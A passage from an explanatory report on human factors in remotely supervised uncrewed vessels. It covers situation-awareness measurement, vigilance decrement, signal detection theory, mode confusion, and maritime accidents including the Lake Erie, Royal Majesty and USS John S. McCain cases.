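The first three would be reassuring only for maritime centres that resemble a nuclear control room. An experienced officer supervising a slow ship in open water from a staffed ROC has most of the same protection, but someone with little sea time who watches a small craft alone has hardly any. Until somebody runs the comparison with maritime operators, it seems safer to assume that the trade-off exists, because the evidence for it is broader and wrongly ignoring it would put other people's boats at risk.

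### How researchers measure awareness

Each of these results depends on finding out what somebody is aware of, and the two usual methods do this very differently.

In Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments and questions the operator. For the encounter with the cargo ship, the experimenter might blank the screens and ask where the ship is, which vessel must give way and how long it will be before they meet. These questions test perception, understanding and projection respectively, and the experimenter checks the answers against the simulation's data. But freezing the simulation interrupts the task, and operators have to answer from memory, so someone who doesn't remember a ship's speed but knows where to find it may do the job well and still get a poor score.

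The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves after a trial. The ten ratings cover the demand of the situation, the supply of attention they had available, and their understanding. The overall score is calculated like this:

awareness = understanding + supply − demand

Self-ratings don't interrupt the operator's task, but people can't report what they have failed to notice. An operator who hasn't noticed an approaching motorboat has no reason to give a low rating. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which SAGAT scores reflected how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART self-ratings were more closely related to their confidence and to how well they thought they had done. The two scores can therefore differ without either measure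 being faulty. The difference may be the most interesting result, because an operator who scores high on SART and low on SAGAT is confident but mistaken about the situation.

Another problem with the formula is that a person's awareness score falls whenever the task feels more demanding, even if they know just as much. The same study, published in October 2026, shows how large this effect can be.

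Wang and colleagues had 18 postgraduates and research staff at Cranfield University monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Information came from camera pictures, a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was, or both. In each trial, after about ten seconds of uneventful travel, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles or drones closed in at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away. Participants reported how many there were, where they had come from and in what order, and then filled in the questionnaires.

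With camera pictures alone, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. With the vest, the drone score rose to 21.5, whether or not people could also see the pictures. The vest did not significantly change their workload ratings.

We can calculate from the published averages what caused the 5.3-point drop between car and drone. Higher demand ratings lowered the score by 5.6 points and lower understanding lowered it by 2.1, while higher ratings for supply, which includes concentration, raised it by 2.4. The drop in the awareness score is therefore about the same size as the rise in how demanding the drone felt, and understanding fell by much less than the overall score. Similarly, people who wore the vest with the screens switched off gave themselves higher overall awareness scores than people with four camera views, but their understanding was not significantly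 better.

The researchers analysed only ratings, so we don't know whether the vest helped anyone locate the hazards more accurately. The tone alerted participants, so they didn't have to notice for themselves that something was happening. Nobody had to take control, and no trial involved a long quiet period. The researchers say that the results may not carry over to slower monitoring or longer sessions. They also note that the drone task had more possible hazard positions (14 against 8) and a more complicated set of vibrations, so it isn't clear which of these made it harder. The study is a reason to try vibration as an extra channel for ROC operators, but it provides little evidence about people who have drifted out of the loop.

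### Whether "loss of situation awareness" explains accidents

In slides from 2000, Endsley's company, SA Technologies, named situation awareness as a major causal factor in 88 per cent of airline accidents involving human error. A figure that high could mean that awareness is extremely important, or that the term is broad enough to fit nearly any mistake.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel took the second view in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). After an accident, investigators know which facts mattered. If the crew did not act on one of them, investigators call this a loss of situation awareness, then give that loss as the cause of the accident. But the phrase is only a more technical way of saying that the crew did not notice something. It doesn't explain why they didn't, or what made some other fact seem more important at the time. Dekker and Hollnagel made the same criticism of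 the term "complacency", and argued that such explanations can't be proved wrong because investigators can always find something the crew should have known.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that awareness can be measured separately from performance. An experimenter can compare an operator's answers with the true state of the simulation before anyone knows how the trial will end. Awareness is also not just another name for the outcome, since someone can understand a situation fully and still choose badly.

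The reply works for experiments. Endsley and Kiris could have found that automation left awareness unchanged, or that people with poor awareness decided just as fast, and either result would have counted against the theory. The reply works less well for accident reports, because nobody measured the crew's awareness before the collision. The investigator has to infer it from what the crew did, which is the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel described.

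The label "loss of situation awareness" can add little to the explanation of an accident, as a collision between two crewed vessels shows. In August 2022 the US Coast Guard cutter Winslow Griesser collided with the small boat Desakata off Puerto Rico. The NTSB's *Collision between US Coast Guard Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata* (2023) identifies two safety issues: an inadequate lookout on both vessels, and the difficulty of detecting small vessels by radar. The Maritime Executive reported the accident under the headline *Poor Situational Awareness Led to Fatal USCG Cutter Collision* (2023). "Poor situational awareness" is a fair description of both crews, but an owner would need the findings about the lookout and the radar to know what to fix.

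The term can still help investigators if it leads them to ask what information was available to the operator, whether the operator looked at it, and whether they understood it. A collision on Lake Erie is a good test, because the answer to the first question makes the other two almost irrelevant.

### The Lake Erie collision

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a recreational motorboat ran into an uncrewed research vessel about six miles off Monroe, Michigan. The vessel was a SeaTrac SP-48, under 16 feet long and shaped like a surfboard. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was using it to collect water samples. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released its findings on 27 October 2026.

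Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that the uncrewed vessel in the collision was operating in "adapted hold", a mode that brought it back to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. The software could do this without help, but it could not assess or avoid nearby traffic. A remote pilot was monitoring from shore. The NTSB called this monitoring passive and found it insufficient for an area that recreational boats often use.

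The uncrewed research vessel's pilot was working from home, and its navigation cameras were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). At about 19:12, a 45-foot boat hit the vessel at about 20 knots. The impact threw the boat's driver to the deck, causing minor injuries, and wreckage jammed in one of the boat's propeller units. The damage came to about $100,000 for the boat and $186,000 for the research vessel, which was a total loss.

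The driver had six decades of boating experience but never saw the vessel he hit. Only about a foot of its hull stood above the water, in waves of about three feet, and its fibreglass would have reflected little radar signal. It had no horn or other way to sound a warning. The NTSB thought the driver had only a limited chance of spotting it.

He had also given himself few other ways to find it. Swanson (2026) reports in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* that the boat's radar mast was folded down and that the driver wasn't monitoring the radio or the chart plotter, an electronic chart that can display other vessels. The boat had no working automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a vessel's position and receives other vessels' broadcasts. None of this broke the equipment rules for a boat that size.

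The driver had no AIS data to consult, and accounts differ on whether AIS would have helped. The Maritime Executive writes that it would have shown the research vessel's position and movements, but Schuler reports that the AIS typically used on recreational boats in the area was unlikely to detect the vessel.

The table separates the pilot's lack of awareness from the other problems.

| What went wrong | What kind of problem it was | Could the pilot have solved it by watching the screens more closely? |
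|---|---|---|
| The pilot did not act on the approaching boat | Apparently a lack of awareness, at the level of perception | Probably not, with the cameras off |
| The cameras were off | Equipment aboard but not in use | No; someone had to switch them on |
| The software could not assess or avoid traffic | Missing capability | No |
| The vessel could not sound a warning | Missing equipment | No |
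| The vessel was hard to see and gave little radar return | Design | No |
| The pilot monitored passively in busy water | Working practice | Only with a view of the traffic |
| The boat had no radar or AIS in use | Equipment missing or unused on the other vessel | No |

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the pilot ever had situation awareness of the boat, or a way to get it, so it would be misleading to say that the pilot lost it. The boat was sending no AIS signal, and the cameras that might have shown it were off. The NTSB attributed the vessel's lack of a proper lookout to inadequate monitoring together with the vessel's poor visibility to others.

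The collision isn't a clear case of complacency either. As far as anyone has reported, the automation, "adapted hold", did its job of keeping the vessel near its waypoints, and the pilot may have been right to trust it to do that. The mistake was to treat a vessel that could hold its position as one that could be left alone among fast boats. We don't know whether this was the pilot's own mistake or NOAA's normal practice.

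Awareness would still have been useful. A boat at 20 knots takes three minutes to cover a nautical mile. If a pilot had seen the boat at that distance and steered the vessel out of its path at only 3 knots, the vessel could have moved about 280 metres before the boat arrived. This assumes a working camera, a pilot watching its feed and an immediate response. A radio call probably wouldn't have helped, because the boat's driver wasn't listening.

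Newer vessels on the Great Lakes have more of the features this one lacked. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes the sail-assisted drones it planned to deploy there from May to October 2026 as highly visible, with radar, cameras and collision-avoidance software. Operators monitor them around the clock and can take manual control. If an operator misses an approaching boat, investigators will have reason to ask whether the operator was paying attention and understood the situation, because the boat should at least have appeared on a screen.

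## Attention over long watches

An operator can miss a boat that is plainly on the screen, and this becomes more likely as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. Complacency can make it worse, but it also occurs in people who have no automation to rely on.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more submarine blips they missed, despite long training and strong motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, as the US National Research Council's *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993) recounts.

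In Mackworth's experiment, published in 1948, people watched a 6-inch pointer move around a blank white dial, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to report the jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double jumps per half-hour, while Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (2022) gives 12 in 20 minutes. At the lower rate, about one movement in 150 was a double jump.

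Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the decline drastic, which seems strong for a loss of that size. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

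Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from Mackworth's experiments, in which observers kept detecting signals after that point but missed more of them. Observers in such experiments also tend to miss many signals from the start. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories. Detection began at about 85 per cent in one and around 70 per cent in the other two, where it ended only slightly above 50 per cent.

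Mackworth also tried several ways of changing the result. A break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another version, people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply an hour into the session, when the message came and encouraged them to try harder. In a third version, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where people had been told to expect more signals, but this had no effect. The interruption may therefore have helped more than the encouragement.

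### Exhausted or bored

There are two main explanations for the decrement. One is that watching is hard work, and a continuous watch uses up people's limited attention faster than they can restore it. The other is that watching gives people too little to do, so their minds wander. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what should make the decrement worse.

The best evidence for exhaustion is that people do worse when there is more to inspect. In a typical experiment, the signals are slightly brighter flashes among a stream of ordinary ones. If the flashes come faster, people miss more signals and their performance usually declines more steeply, even when the proportion of signals stays the same. People also do worse when the timing is irregular, probably because they can no longer rest between flashes. When Harry Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, the decline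 began with the first signal.

The decline also disappeared when Fisk and Schneider had people practice a detection task for several hundred trials, until they could do it almost without effort. The boredom explanation doesn't easily account for this, since an effortless task should leave more room for the mind to wander.

But exhaustion does not explain the effect of the telephone message very well, because people improved at once without any rest. In a similar experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. That is a short rest, but it may be long enough to bring someone's attention back. Jack Adams and his colleagues also had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours and found little or no decline. If attention simply ran out, that should have been among the worst conditions. Their performance was steady but not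 especially good, since they still missed many signals.

Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover all the results, and that several causes often operate together. This seems true of remote operations centres. An operator watching Seahawk cross empty ocean is probably more at risk from boredom, while one assessing dozens of contacts in a busy strait could become exhausted.

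### Failing to see and failing to report

An operator might fail to report a small boat because it no longer stands out from the waves, or because they noticed something and decided it wasn't worth reporting. A count of missed boats can't distinguish these cases, so researchers use signal detection theory, which also takes false alarms into account.

The hit rate is the share of real signals that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the observer reports as signals. From these, researchers calculate two numbers:

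sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the observer can tell signals from everything else, and a value of zero means they are guessing. The criterion measures how convincing something has to look before the observer reports it as a signal.

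Suppose an operator is watching for small boats on camera. Early in the watch, the operator reports 90 per cent of the boats and mistakes 5 per cent of the waves for boats. Two hours later, the figures are 75 per cent and 2 per cent. The last row of the table shows a different operator, who performs as well as the first one did at the start while looking at the screen, but looks away for a sixth of the time.

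| Situation | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Two hours later | 75% | 2% | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| As early in the watch, but looking away a sixth of the time | 75% | 4.2% | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The first operator's sensitivity has fallen only slightly, so eyesight and judgement have hardly deteriorated. The criterion has risen a lot, and that change alone would have cut hits to 78 per cent. Most of the loss therefore comes from the operator being more reluctant to report.

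John Swets reviewed the research in 1977 and found that observers consistently became stricter about reporting signals as time passed, and that this often explained the whole decline in detections. Judi See and her colleagues disagreed in 1995, after analysing 138 experimental conditions and finding that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them.

David Thomson and his colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this loss of sensitivity could be an illusion. In many modern experiments, observers make hardly any false alarms at the start. If they then become more reluctant to report anything, hits can fall but false alarms can't fall much further, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity. To test this, Thomson's team asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a list of words. For some people, the list included occasional names of other creatures, which were easy to mistake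 for targets. When the researchers compared only responses to targets and these lures, they found that people had become more reluctant to respond but no less sensitive. Other researchers disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate think that rejecting every finding of lower sensitivity goes too far.

In the last row of the table, the operator who looks away appears to have lost sensitivity and become stricter, although neither has happened. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani tried to separate such lapses from real changes in sensitivity or strictness by varying the strength of the signals. Somebody who is losing sensitivity should still notice very strong signals, but somebody who isn't paying attention will miss those too. They found evidence of all three causes. Another group applied the method to an earlier, larger experiment and found lapses where the original analysis had found a loss of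 sensitivity. That supports the idea that operators' minds wander, at least for those tasks.

Observers may become stricter about what they report because they learn how rare signals are. Practice sessions usually contain many more signals than the real test, so people first expect too many and then adjust. This idea is called probability matching, because people gradually bring the number of signals they report into line with the number that occur. The psychologist Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for it. In another experiment, observers reported more real signals when signals were common, but also made more false alarms.

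This kind of adjustment is reasonable on average, but an operator who has spent months watching harmless contacts will have learned to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may need a lot of evidence to believe otherwise.

### Why alarms don't settle the matter

An alarm seems like an obvious remedy, since a computer doesn't get bored. But rare events cause trouble for alarms too.

Suppose a vessel's sensors detect 100,000 contacts, of which 1 in 1,000 is a real threat. The alarm sounds for 99 per cent of real threats and only 1 per cent of harmless contacts.

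- There are 100 real threats, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them.
- There are 99,900 harmless contacts, and the alarm sounds for 999 of them.
- The operator hears 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. That is about 9 per cent.

More than nine alarms in ten are therefore false, even though the equipment is working properly, and the operator will probably learn to expect a false one. If operators treated alarms as Craig's observers treated signals, they would act on only about one in eleven. With no way to tell which alarms were real, they would then respond to about 9 of the 99 real threats. This is an extreme case, because a real operator can look at the radar before deciding. But that check is also a judgement about a rare event, and after hundreds of false alarms the operator may naturally make it more slowly or less carefully.

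Engineers can make the alarm stricter. For half its alarms to be real threats, it would have to sound for only 0.1 per cent of harmless contacts while still catching 99 per cent of threats. But with the same sensors and software, a stricter alarm will also miss more threats. Like the operator, the alarm has a criterion, and a designer who worries more about collisions than false alarms will tend to set it low.

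### Four hours with little to do

Most vigilance experiments keep people in front of a display with nothing else to do. Mary Cummings and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to know what operators do when they are free to amuse themselves. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-hour simulation in which each participant supervised several uncrewed vehicles. The system prompted them for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

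Hart's master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The researchers tested 39 people and obtained complete data from 30, aged 19 to 32. Each participant had four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones, with only four targets to find in four hours. Participants sat three to a room with food, magazines, internet access and their own phones, while a camera recorded where they were looking. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

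On average, the participants focused on the task for 34 per cent of the time. For another 22 per cent, they watched the screen while doing something else, such as eating. They were completely distracted for the remaining 44 per cent. Focused attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off.

The operators also did more than their tasks required, evidently because they wanted something to do. The required tasks took up less than 2 per cent of their time, but they spent about 11 per cent of it operating the system. Those who had fewer prompts were just as busy as the rest.

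The top performer paid full or partial attention for most of the session. But the runner-up scored only 1 per cent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time, and four of the best five were distracted for more than a third. Hart describes a second-placed man who spent about two hours debating politics with someone else in the room. He looked back at his screen once every 86 seconds on average, which was enough for him to do well.

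Looking every 86 seconds on average might not be enough at sea. A motorboat at 20 knots covers nearly half a nautical mile in that time, and some of the gaps between the operator's glances must have been longer. He could safely look away because his simulated vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map.

MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment can't show that distraction helped, because all participants had access to the same distractions and chose how much to use them. People who manage their attention well may cope with distractions better. In Hart's analysis, participants who spent more time focused tended to score higher, though the relationship was weak.

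People generally reacted faster to the system's prompts as the four-hour watch went on, even though they paid less attention. Practice might explain this. The result suggests that a distracted operator could still respond promptly in a handover, but it is less reassuring about a takeover, which comes without a prompt.

The same laboratory later tested whether periodic alerts could bring people's attention back. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but may not have suited those who could concentrate without them.

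### Drone crews

Military drone crews have done this kind of work for years, and their missions are often monotonous. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) cites several studies that link these missions to fatigue, boredom and distraction. Gunn and colleagues also found a vigilance decrement in a simulation of drone work.

Crews of the Predator, an armed US Air Force drone, could work shifts of up to 12 hours, according to MIT News. They spent most of that time watching and waiting, sometimes for someone to enter or leave a single house. Lawrence Spinetta, who had commanded a Predator squadron, said attention to detail "can go out the window when boredom sets in". He also said missions could run for months without a day of rest.

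Spinetta is a credible witness to what the work is like, but he did not measure how many events his crews missed, and his account cannot separate the effects of boredom from those of lack of sleep. A vigilance decrement develops during a watch, and a break can reverse it, but an operator who comes to a night shift after sleeping badly may be slow from the first minute. Klein and Feltmate note that losing about four hours of sleep produces moderate to large effects on a simple reaction test, even when the test lasts only three minutes.

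### Whether the decline carries over to real work

Some researchers doubt that the laboratory results apply well to real jobs. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and complained that the decline was "more presumed than established". Most researchers had given participants very little practice, and few had properly measured how well participants could detect the signals before the watch began. When the signal was stationary, the decline was small, and almost all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. The decline was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. He also noted that more complex tasks were less prone to a decline.

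Peter Hancock went further in 2013 and blamed the design of laboratory displays. He argued that they bore people and take away their sense of control, and that a real workplace needn't do either. Joel Warm and his colleagues disagreed, arguing that automation turns more and more jobs into monitoring, so the problem will spread to real work however good the displays are.

Hancock's criticism is partly fair, since an operator who can change the camera view, adjust the route and talk to colleagues is not in the same position as someone watching Mackworth's clock. But a shore operator supervising one reliable vessel in open water may have very little reason to do any of those things, and the job then starts to resemble the one Warm described.

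Signals are also rarer in real work than in the laboratory. Mackworth's observers had one every two or three minutes, while an operator ashore might wait weeks for a dangerous one. People are more likely to miss signals when they are rare, so an operator may start a watch with a low chance of noticing the event. In that case, performance could stay steady throughout the watch and still be poor. Experiments with maritime operators haven't settled the question, partly because they are short. Veitch and colleagues compared 5 minutes of monitoring with 30, and even 30 minutes is a small fraction of a working shift.

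### The Baltimore collision

A 2024 collision at Baltimore shows how hard it can be to tell which of these problems was responsible. The uncrewed vessel VICAR 602 was 48 hours into a 72-hour test, with its collision avoidance switched off. Its crew supervised it from a nearby boat, not an ROC. According to the US Coast Guard's report, published in March 2026, the crew had been cut from three people to two, and both were looking away when the vessel collided.

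The crew had changed shift two hours earlier, so the two days of testing don't show that the people on watch were tired. Poor sleep between shifts could have left them tired, but that would need separate evidence.

The collision is not a clear example of a vigilance decrement, although two hours is long enough for one, since most of Mackworth's decline came in the first half-hour. Mackworth's observers missed signals in front of them, on a clock they were supposed to be watching, whereas this crew could not have seen the danger at that moment, however sensitive to it or willing to report it they were. In signal detection theory, this was a lapse. Boredom, another task or an ordinary conversation could have caused it.

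The smaller crew made such a lapse more likely. If each person looks away 44 per cent of the time, as the participants in the MIT experiment did, and does so independently, two people will both be looking away 19 per cent of the time, and three people 9 per cent. The real difference could be smaller, because people who work together distract one another. During the political debate that Hart described, whenever one participant's debating partner turned to his screen, she turned to a project on her laptop and neglected her own mission.

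Unlike an operator ashore, the crew could see the vessel and the water around it directly, so poor camera images or a delayed link can't explain why they missed the danger. With collision avoidance switched off, the vessel depended entirely on at least one of two people looking in the right direction.

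## Mode confusion

An alert operator looking at the right screen can still give the wrong command because the vessel is in a different mode than they think. A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it behaves and what a given command does. For example, pushing a stick forward might make a vessel speed up in one mode, but move it 5 metres and stop it in another. A lower speed limit isn't a new mode, because the stick still does the same thing, only more slowly. The "adapted hold" that kept the Lake Erie research vessel near its waypoints was a mode, and so is an ordinary autopilot.

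Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode the operator believes is active and the mode that is actually active. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, the resulting errors require both a person who has lost track of the mode and a system that responds to the same input differently in different modes.

### How operators lose track

Much of the early evidence comes from airliners. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. Just before take-off, each pilot explained how they would abort it at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the thrust and brake.

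Pulling the levers back is not enough at 40 knots, because until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Above that speed, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. The same pull therefore has different results at different speeds, although nobody presses a button to cause the change. Only four pilots immediately said that they would disconnect the autothrottle, and one of them didn't know why it was necessary.

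A mode can also change as a side effect of a command. In 1990 an airliner crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. In Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft happened to be within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, the selection also switched it into "open descent", a mode that let the engines go to idle. The crew discovered this about ten seconds before impact.

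Poor displays make mode changes harder to notice. In one airliner, pilots used the same window to enter either a rate or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees.

Sometimes the operator's mental model, the simplified picture of the machine they reason from, doesn't include the state. Seven of the 20 pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because a few of the pilots who mishandled the aborted take-off could describe the modes correctly after the flight.

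Most of the pilots easily handled routine jobs such as changing the route, so an operator's competence on an ordinary watch is weak evidence that they understand the modes.

The aviation researcher Earl Wiener said that pilots of automated aircraft most often ask three questions: what is the system up to, what is the reason for it, and what comes next? In 1995 Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, how they got into that mode. An operator ashore who sees Seahawk slow down in open water would have reason to ask all four. The vessel may have detected another ship, lost a sensor or reached the end of its route, and each calls for a different response.

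Older automation changed mode only on command, so an operator who was wrong about the mode usually did no harm until they touched the controls. A vessel that changes mode by itself can get into trouble while the operator does nothing.

### A formal test

Engineers can look for some of these problems before a vessel goes to sea. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method in 2002 that compares the machine with the operator's model of it:

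1. List the machine's states and every event that moves it from one to another, including events the operator doesn't start.
2. Do the same for the operator's simplified model, using only what the training and the display provide.
3. Decide which differences between states matter for the job. An operator needs to know whether the stick steers the vessel, but not which of two computers is running the software.
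4. Start both models in the same state, feed them the same events, and look for a point where they diverge in a way that matters.

Degani and Heymann called such a divergence an error state. They also looked for mode changes that the operator could make but hasn't been told about, and for changes that the operator expects but the machine won't make. The method is a form of formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a model of a system has a desired property, as Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*.

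Take an invented survey boat with four modes. In route following, it ignores the stick. In position holding, each push of the stick moves the point it is holding by 5 metres. In remote steering, pushing the stick forward makes it accelerate to 6 knots. In return on lost link, it heads for its launch point and can't receive commands. It changes mode like this:

| Event | Mode before | Mode after | What starts the change |
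|---|---|---|---|
| Operator presses "Route" | Position holding or remote steering | Route following | Operator |
| Operator presses "Hold" | Route following or remote steering | Position holding | Operator |
| Operator presses "Steer" | Route following or position holding | Remote steering | Operator |
| Boat reaches its last waypoint | Route following | Position holding | Software |
| Link has been down for 10 seconds | Any mode except return | Return on lost link | Software |
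| Link comes back | Return on lost link | Position holding | Software |

This makes 11 transitions, counting each starting mode separately, and the software starts five of them.

Suppose the operator knows that the boat turns for home when it loses the link, but assumes it goes back to its previous mode when the link returns. We can run the two models side by side.

| Step | Event | What the boat does | What the operator believes |
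|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator presses "Steer" | Remote steering | Remote steering |
| 2 | Link drops for 12 seconds | Return on lost link | Return on lost link |
| 3 | Link comes back | Position holding | Remote steering |
| 4 | Operator pushes the stick forward | Moves 5 metres and stops | It should be accelerating |

The models diverge at step 3, but the operator can't discover this until step 4. The difference could be serious if a motorboat is approaching. At 6 knots the uncrewed vessel would cover about 90 metres in half a minute, but now it moves 5 metres and waits. The operator may well conclude that a thruster has failed.

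Teaching operators the missing transition helps only if they can tell how long the link was down. If the picture freezes for 9 seconds, the boat stays in remote steering, but if it freezes for 11 seconds, the boat holds position. Even a perfectly trained operator has to guess which mode the boat is in unless the console shows it.

The test relies on someone's written version of the operator's model, but real operators may hold a different model, or several. It finds places where confusion is possible but does not estimate how often it will occur. It would also miss the error made by the pilots who could explain the autothrottle afterwards, since they had a correct model but failed to apply it.

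### Adding vessels

Suppose the same operator now supervises three boats, each with a fifth mode in which it drifts with its engine stopped. Each boat can be in any of five modes regardless of the others, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. The operator must also know which boat the stick commands, which brings the total to 375.

That figure matters more to an engineer, who may have to test all the combinations, than to the operator, who has only four things to track. But four things are still harder to get right than one. If the operator is right about each 95 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the operator will be right about all four only 81 per cent of the time.

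Being wrong about which boat is selected may be the worst of these mistakes. The operator pushes the stick to move one boat out of danger, but it stays where it is and another boat, perhaps one alongside a quay, accelerates instead.

### Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

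The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston, with its autopilot following a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to an antenna cable that separated about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, and did not allow for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The ship drifted off its route at an average of only about half a knot, but it did so for more than 33 hours.

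The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about 3 inches high in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The main console went on displaying the ship on its intended route.

In terms of Degani and Heymann's test, two very important machine states produced the same display, so even an officer who fully understood the console could not have used it to tell them apart.

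The officers seem to have relied on an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. The autopilot made that estimate by dead reckoning from heading and speed data. Once the receiver fell back to dead reckoning from the same data, the two positions nearly matched, so the alarm never sounded. The positions the officers plotted by hand every hour were no better as a check, because they came from the same receiver.

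The officers had other ways to discover the error. The ship carried a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected it and assumed it was the right one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts then reported lights that did not belong on the route, and the second officer did nothing in response.

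*On Your Watch* retraces the same events to examine how the automation contributed to them, and argues for making automated systems better team players. The Royal Majesty's receiver would have been a better team player if it had continuously displayed the loss of satellite signal where the officers were looking.

### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured. The crew believed they had lost steering, but it was working throughout.

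The crew could steer the destroyer from five places. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) recounts that the captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time. The captain ordered a second sailor at a neighbouring station called the lee helm to take over the engines. During the change, someone mistakenly transferred the steering to the lee helm too. The helmsman's wheel stopped working, and he reported a loss of steering.

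The system was in "backup manual" mode, in which any station could take control without permission from the station that had it. The captain had chosen this mode earlier that morning. According to gCaptain, he often did so because he distrusted the navigation system, which had indicated more than 60 "major steering faults" that month. His choice was understandable, but requiring permission would have prevented the accidental transfer.

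The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to starboard to counter the current. Without that correction, the ship began turning to port, towards the tanker. The captain then ordered a lower speed, which exposed a second mode problem. Crews could link the two throttles, so that moving one changed both engines, or leave them separate. The sailor at the lee helm slowed only the port propeller, apparently without realising that the throttles were separate. The starboard propeller kept driving the ship forward, so the ship turned faster.

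In the last minute, control of the steering moved from a station at the stern to the helm and back. When the sailors at the stern took control, they tested the steering by swinging the rudder 33 degrees to port. The ships collided less than three minutes after the helmsman's report.

In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the NTSB concluded that the crew would have regained steering and probably avoided the collision if they had pressed an emergency override button on the bridge console when the wheel seemed to stop working. They could have done this without knowing which station had control, or even that they had a mode problem and not a broken rudder.

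### HMNZS Manawanui

The Royal New Zealand Navy lost its survey ship Manawanui on a reef off Samoa in October 2024. The ship was heading towards land and didn't respond when the crew tried to change direction. They thought the thruster controls had failed, but the navy's court of inquiry found that they hadn't realised the autopilot was still engaged. The ship grounded, caught fire and sank, though all 75 people aboard got off.

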